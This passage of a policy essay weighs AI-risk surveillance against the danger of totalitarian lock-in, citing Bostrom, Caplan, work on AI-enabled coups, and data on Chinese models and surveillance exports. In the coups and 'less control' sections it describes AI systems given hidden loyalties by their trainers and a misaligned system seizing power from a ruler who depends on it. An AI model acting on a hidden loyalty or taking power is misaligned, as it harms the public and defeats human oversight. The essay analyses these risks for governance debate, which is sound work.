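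Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

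Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, so a state facing such a technology would have to catch them while they were preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they do, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would take less than 1 percent of world output. The system would also have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because instructions could spread online within days.

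Bostrom accepts that such surveillance would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could switch on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it operates, and adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a crisis. He gives no overall verdict on whether the surveillance would be desirable. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that critics sometimes miss this.

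Huemer (2020), a philosopher better known for defending anarchism, thinks the benefits of tyranny could outweigh its harms once a single criminal can kill enormous numbers of people. He writes that communist states had very little crime because everyone feared the state, but that their poverty and oppression far outweighed this benefit. His claim about low crime is doubtful, however. The criminologist William Pridemore (2001) found in mortality records that Russia's murder rate had equaled or exceeded America's since at least the mid-1960s. The Soviet government had kept the figures secret.

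Bostrom's argument justifies much less than China's information control. It supports the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, which don't include criticizing a government. He also warns that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars relied on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively. If the main AI danger comes from rival states or laboratories racing each other, watching citizens will do little to reduce it.

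The case for watching citizens therefore depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. At present few organisations can train the most powerful models, so inspectors can watch them instead of the whole population. Dangerous open-weight models would change this, because anyone could run them. Even then, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. In biology, for example, he proposes tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order.

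### Stable totalitarianism and AI-enabled coups

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that fear of catastrophe could cause a worse one (Econlib, 2005, extracts from his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*). He argues that totalitarian governments have so far been short-lived and that succession was their main weakness. Killing fell after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives. A regime could try to produce more loyal successors by shutting out foreign influence, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

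In 2008, Caplan estimated on Econlib that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. If that risk were constant, it would be about half a percent per century. He called the estimate guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over the danger. In its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, considers this outcome less likely than some other catastrophes, though with great uncertainty.

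Caplan also makes a point in favour of authoritarian oversight in his chapter. According to Bayesian Investor's review, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. China's handling of SARS fits this view.

AI could remove the weakness Caplan relied on. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems, which don't exist yet, could preserve a set of goals and enforce it for millions of years, because exact copies of those systems need not change goals as human successors do.

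AI could help someone seize power even in a state that is not already authoritarian. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that a coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. AI that can replace soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey only that leader. Whoever trains a system could give it a loyalty hidden from later users. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons.

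Some of the protections they recommend are forms of oversight, such as independent audits for hidden loyalties and rules on what governments may use AI for. They also want several bodies to share access to the strongest systems. So an oversight agency could reduce the danger by inspecting laboratories, but increase it if only the agency or the political leaders it answers to had access to its findings.

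### Weighing catastrophe against lock-in

A simple formula makes the disagreement between Bostrom and Caplan clearer. Suppose a government is considering a new oversight power. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *C* the loss such a catastrophe would cause. Let Δ*q* be the amount by which it raises the probability of lock-in, meaning a regime that people can't remove for a very long time, and *L* the loss from that. Ignoring everyday costs such as money and false accusations, the power is worth having if:

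Δ*p* × *C* > Δ*q* × *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the power lowers the risk of catastrophe from 3 to 2 percent and raises the risk of lock-in from 1 to 1.5 percent. The power is worth having if a catastrophe would be more than half as bad as lock-in. If it instead lowers the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, a catastrophe would have to be more than five times as bad as lock-in.

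*L* depends on how long the regime lasts. If the regime has a constant chance *h* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*h* years on average. With an annual loss of *a*, the total is:

*L* = *a* / *h*

A surveillance tool that lowers *h* from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the expected duration from 50 years to 100 and doubles the loss. In a democracy, the tool can do harm by making lock-in both more likely and longer-lasting. In an already authoritarian state, the main harm is the longer duration.

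Nobody can put reliable numbers into these formulas:

| Quantity | What evidence exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe without the new power | In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100; the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 2 percent | Any way to tell which group is better at such long-range forecasts |
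| Δ*p*, the fall in that probability | Counts of filings, labels and removals | Evidence that any rule has made a severe accident less likely |
| Δ*q*, the rise in the risk of lock-in | Effects of facial recognition on protest; Caplan's guess | A link between fewer protests and longer rule |
| *h*, the yearly chance that a regime ends | The lifespans of past regimes | Evidence on whether AI changes them |
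| *C* and *L*, the two losses | Deaths and economic damage in past disasters and dictatorships | Agreement on how to weigh future generations against lives spent under oppression |

The historical evidence for *h* is also hard to interpret. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, longer than the Soviet Union lasted, and for most of that time it had no useful AI. A long-lived regime may therefore need AI less to stay in power than the argument assumes.

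The formula is still useful without numbers, because some tools score badly whatever *C* and *L* are. Real-name registration would hardly help to contain an escaped AI agent, so Δ*p* is close to zero while Δ*q* probably isn't. Such a rule might still be worth having to prevent fraud, but the risk of catastrophe can't justify it. Inspecting the few companies that train frontier models could plausibly lower the risk without surveillance of the public. Δ*p* can also be negative if fear of punishment makes companies hide accidents they would otherwise report.

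### Reasons to expect less control

Chatbots may weaken censorship. Chinese models still contain some of the information they refuse to discuss, as the tests of Qwen on an American host showed. Someone in China with a copy of an open-weight model could avoid the developer's filter without leaving a record on a company's server. But few people will do this unless they already want forbidden information, as Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing suggests. A state-approved chatbot can also repeat the official account to millions of people who would never have read it in a newspaper. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

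Rulers may also come to depend on systems they can't check. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. That would make it easier for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power. This might make a cautious leadership hesitate, and the Chinese Communist Party has obvious reasons to fear a system that doesn't obey it. But a leader who expects to lose power anyway may take the risk, and control by a misaligned system could be worse for the public than control by the ruler.

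Democracies may also centralise control of information. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) rank the United States best and China worst of six large jurisdictions at protecting free expression in AI. But they worry about a White House order requiring "ideological neutrality" in AI models the government buys. They also criticise the EU for requiring companies to reduce vaguely defined harms to society, and describe how Brazil temporarily blocked the platform X in 2024 after it refused to ban certain accounts. Unlike in China, opponents can challenge such measures. A federal judge struck down a Californian law on political deepfakes, though such challenges work only while governments obey the courts.

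### Chinese models and rules abroad

Rulers elsewhere could also entrench themselves by copying China's methods or buying its technology. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama see this as an attempt to export censorship, but they give no example of a country that has adopted Chinese AI rules as a result.

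Chinese influence is easier to see in older internet law than in AI law. Freedom House reported in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it assessed had attended Chinese training sessions or seminars on new media or information management. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law closely resembled China's. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan, neither of them a democracy, both passed general AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, which is closer to the EU's AI Act than to China's separate regulations for each technology.

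Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese AI rules. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. That November, Singapore's national AI programme based a new model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Microsoft, which competes with Chinese firms, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. DeepSeek is free, and American companies restrict or don't offer their services in these countries, so the figures don't necessarily mean that users or governments prefer Chinese controls.

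Chinese models mainly refuse political requests about China, so a foreign government that adopted one would have to retrain it or add filters to block criticism of itself. Foreign users still get the Chinese restrictions unless someone removes them.

Evidence of adoption is clearest for surveillance equipment. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, with Chinese companies supplying it in 63 and American companies in 32. About half of the advanced democracies used such systems, and the buyers weren't mainly dictatorships. How governments use the systems varies more. After protests in Uganda in November 2020, police said that a camera network from the Chinese company Huawei had helped them arrest more than 800 suspects.

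In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues counted 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition, against 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, particularly in years of unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases, but the study can't show that the equipment caused this, because a government already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy it.
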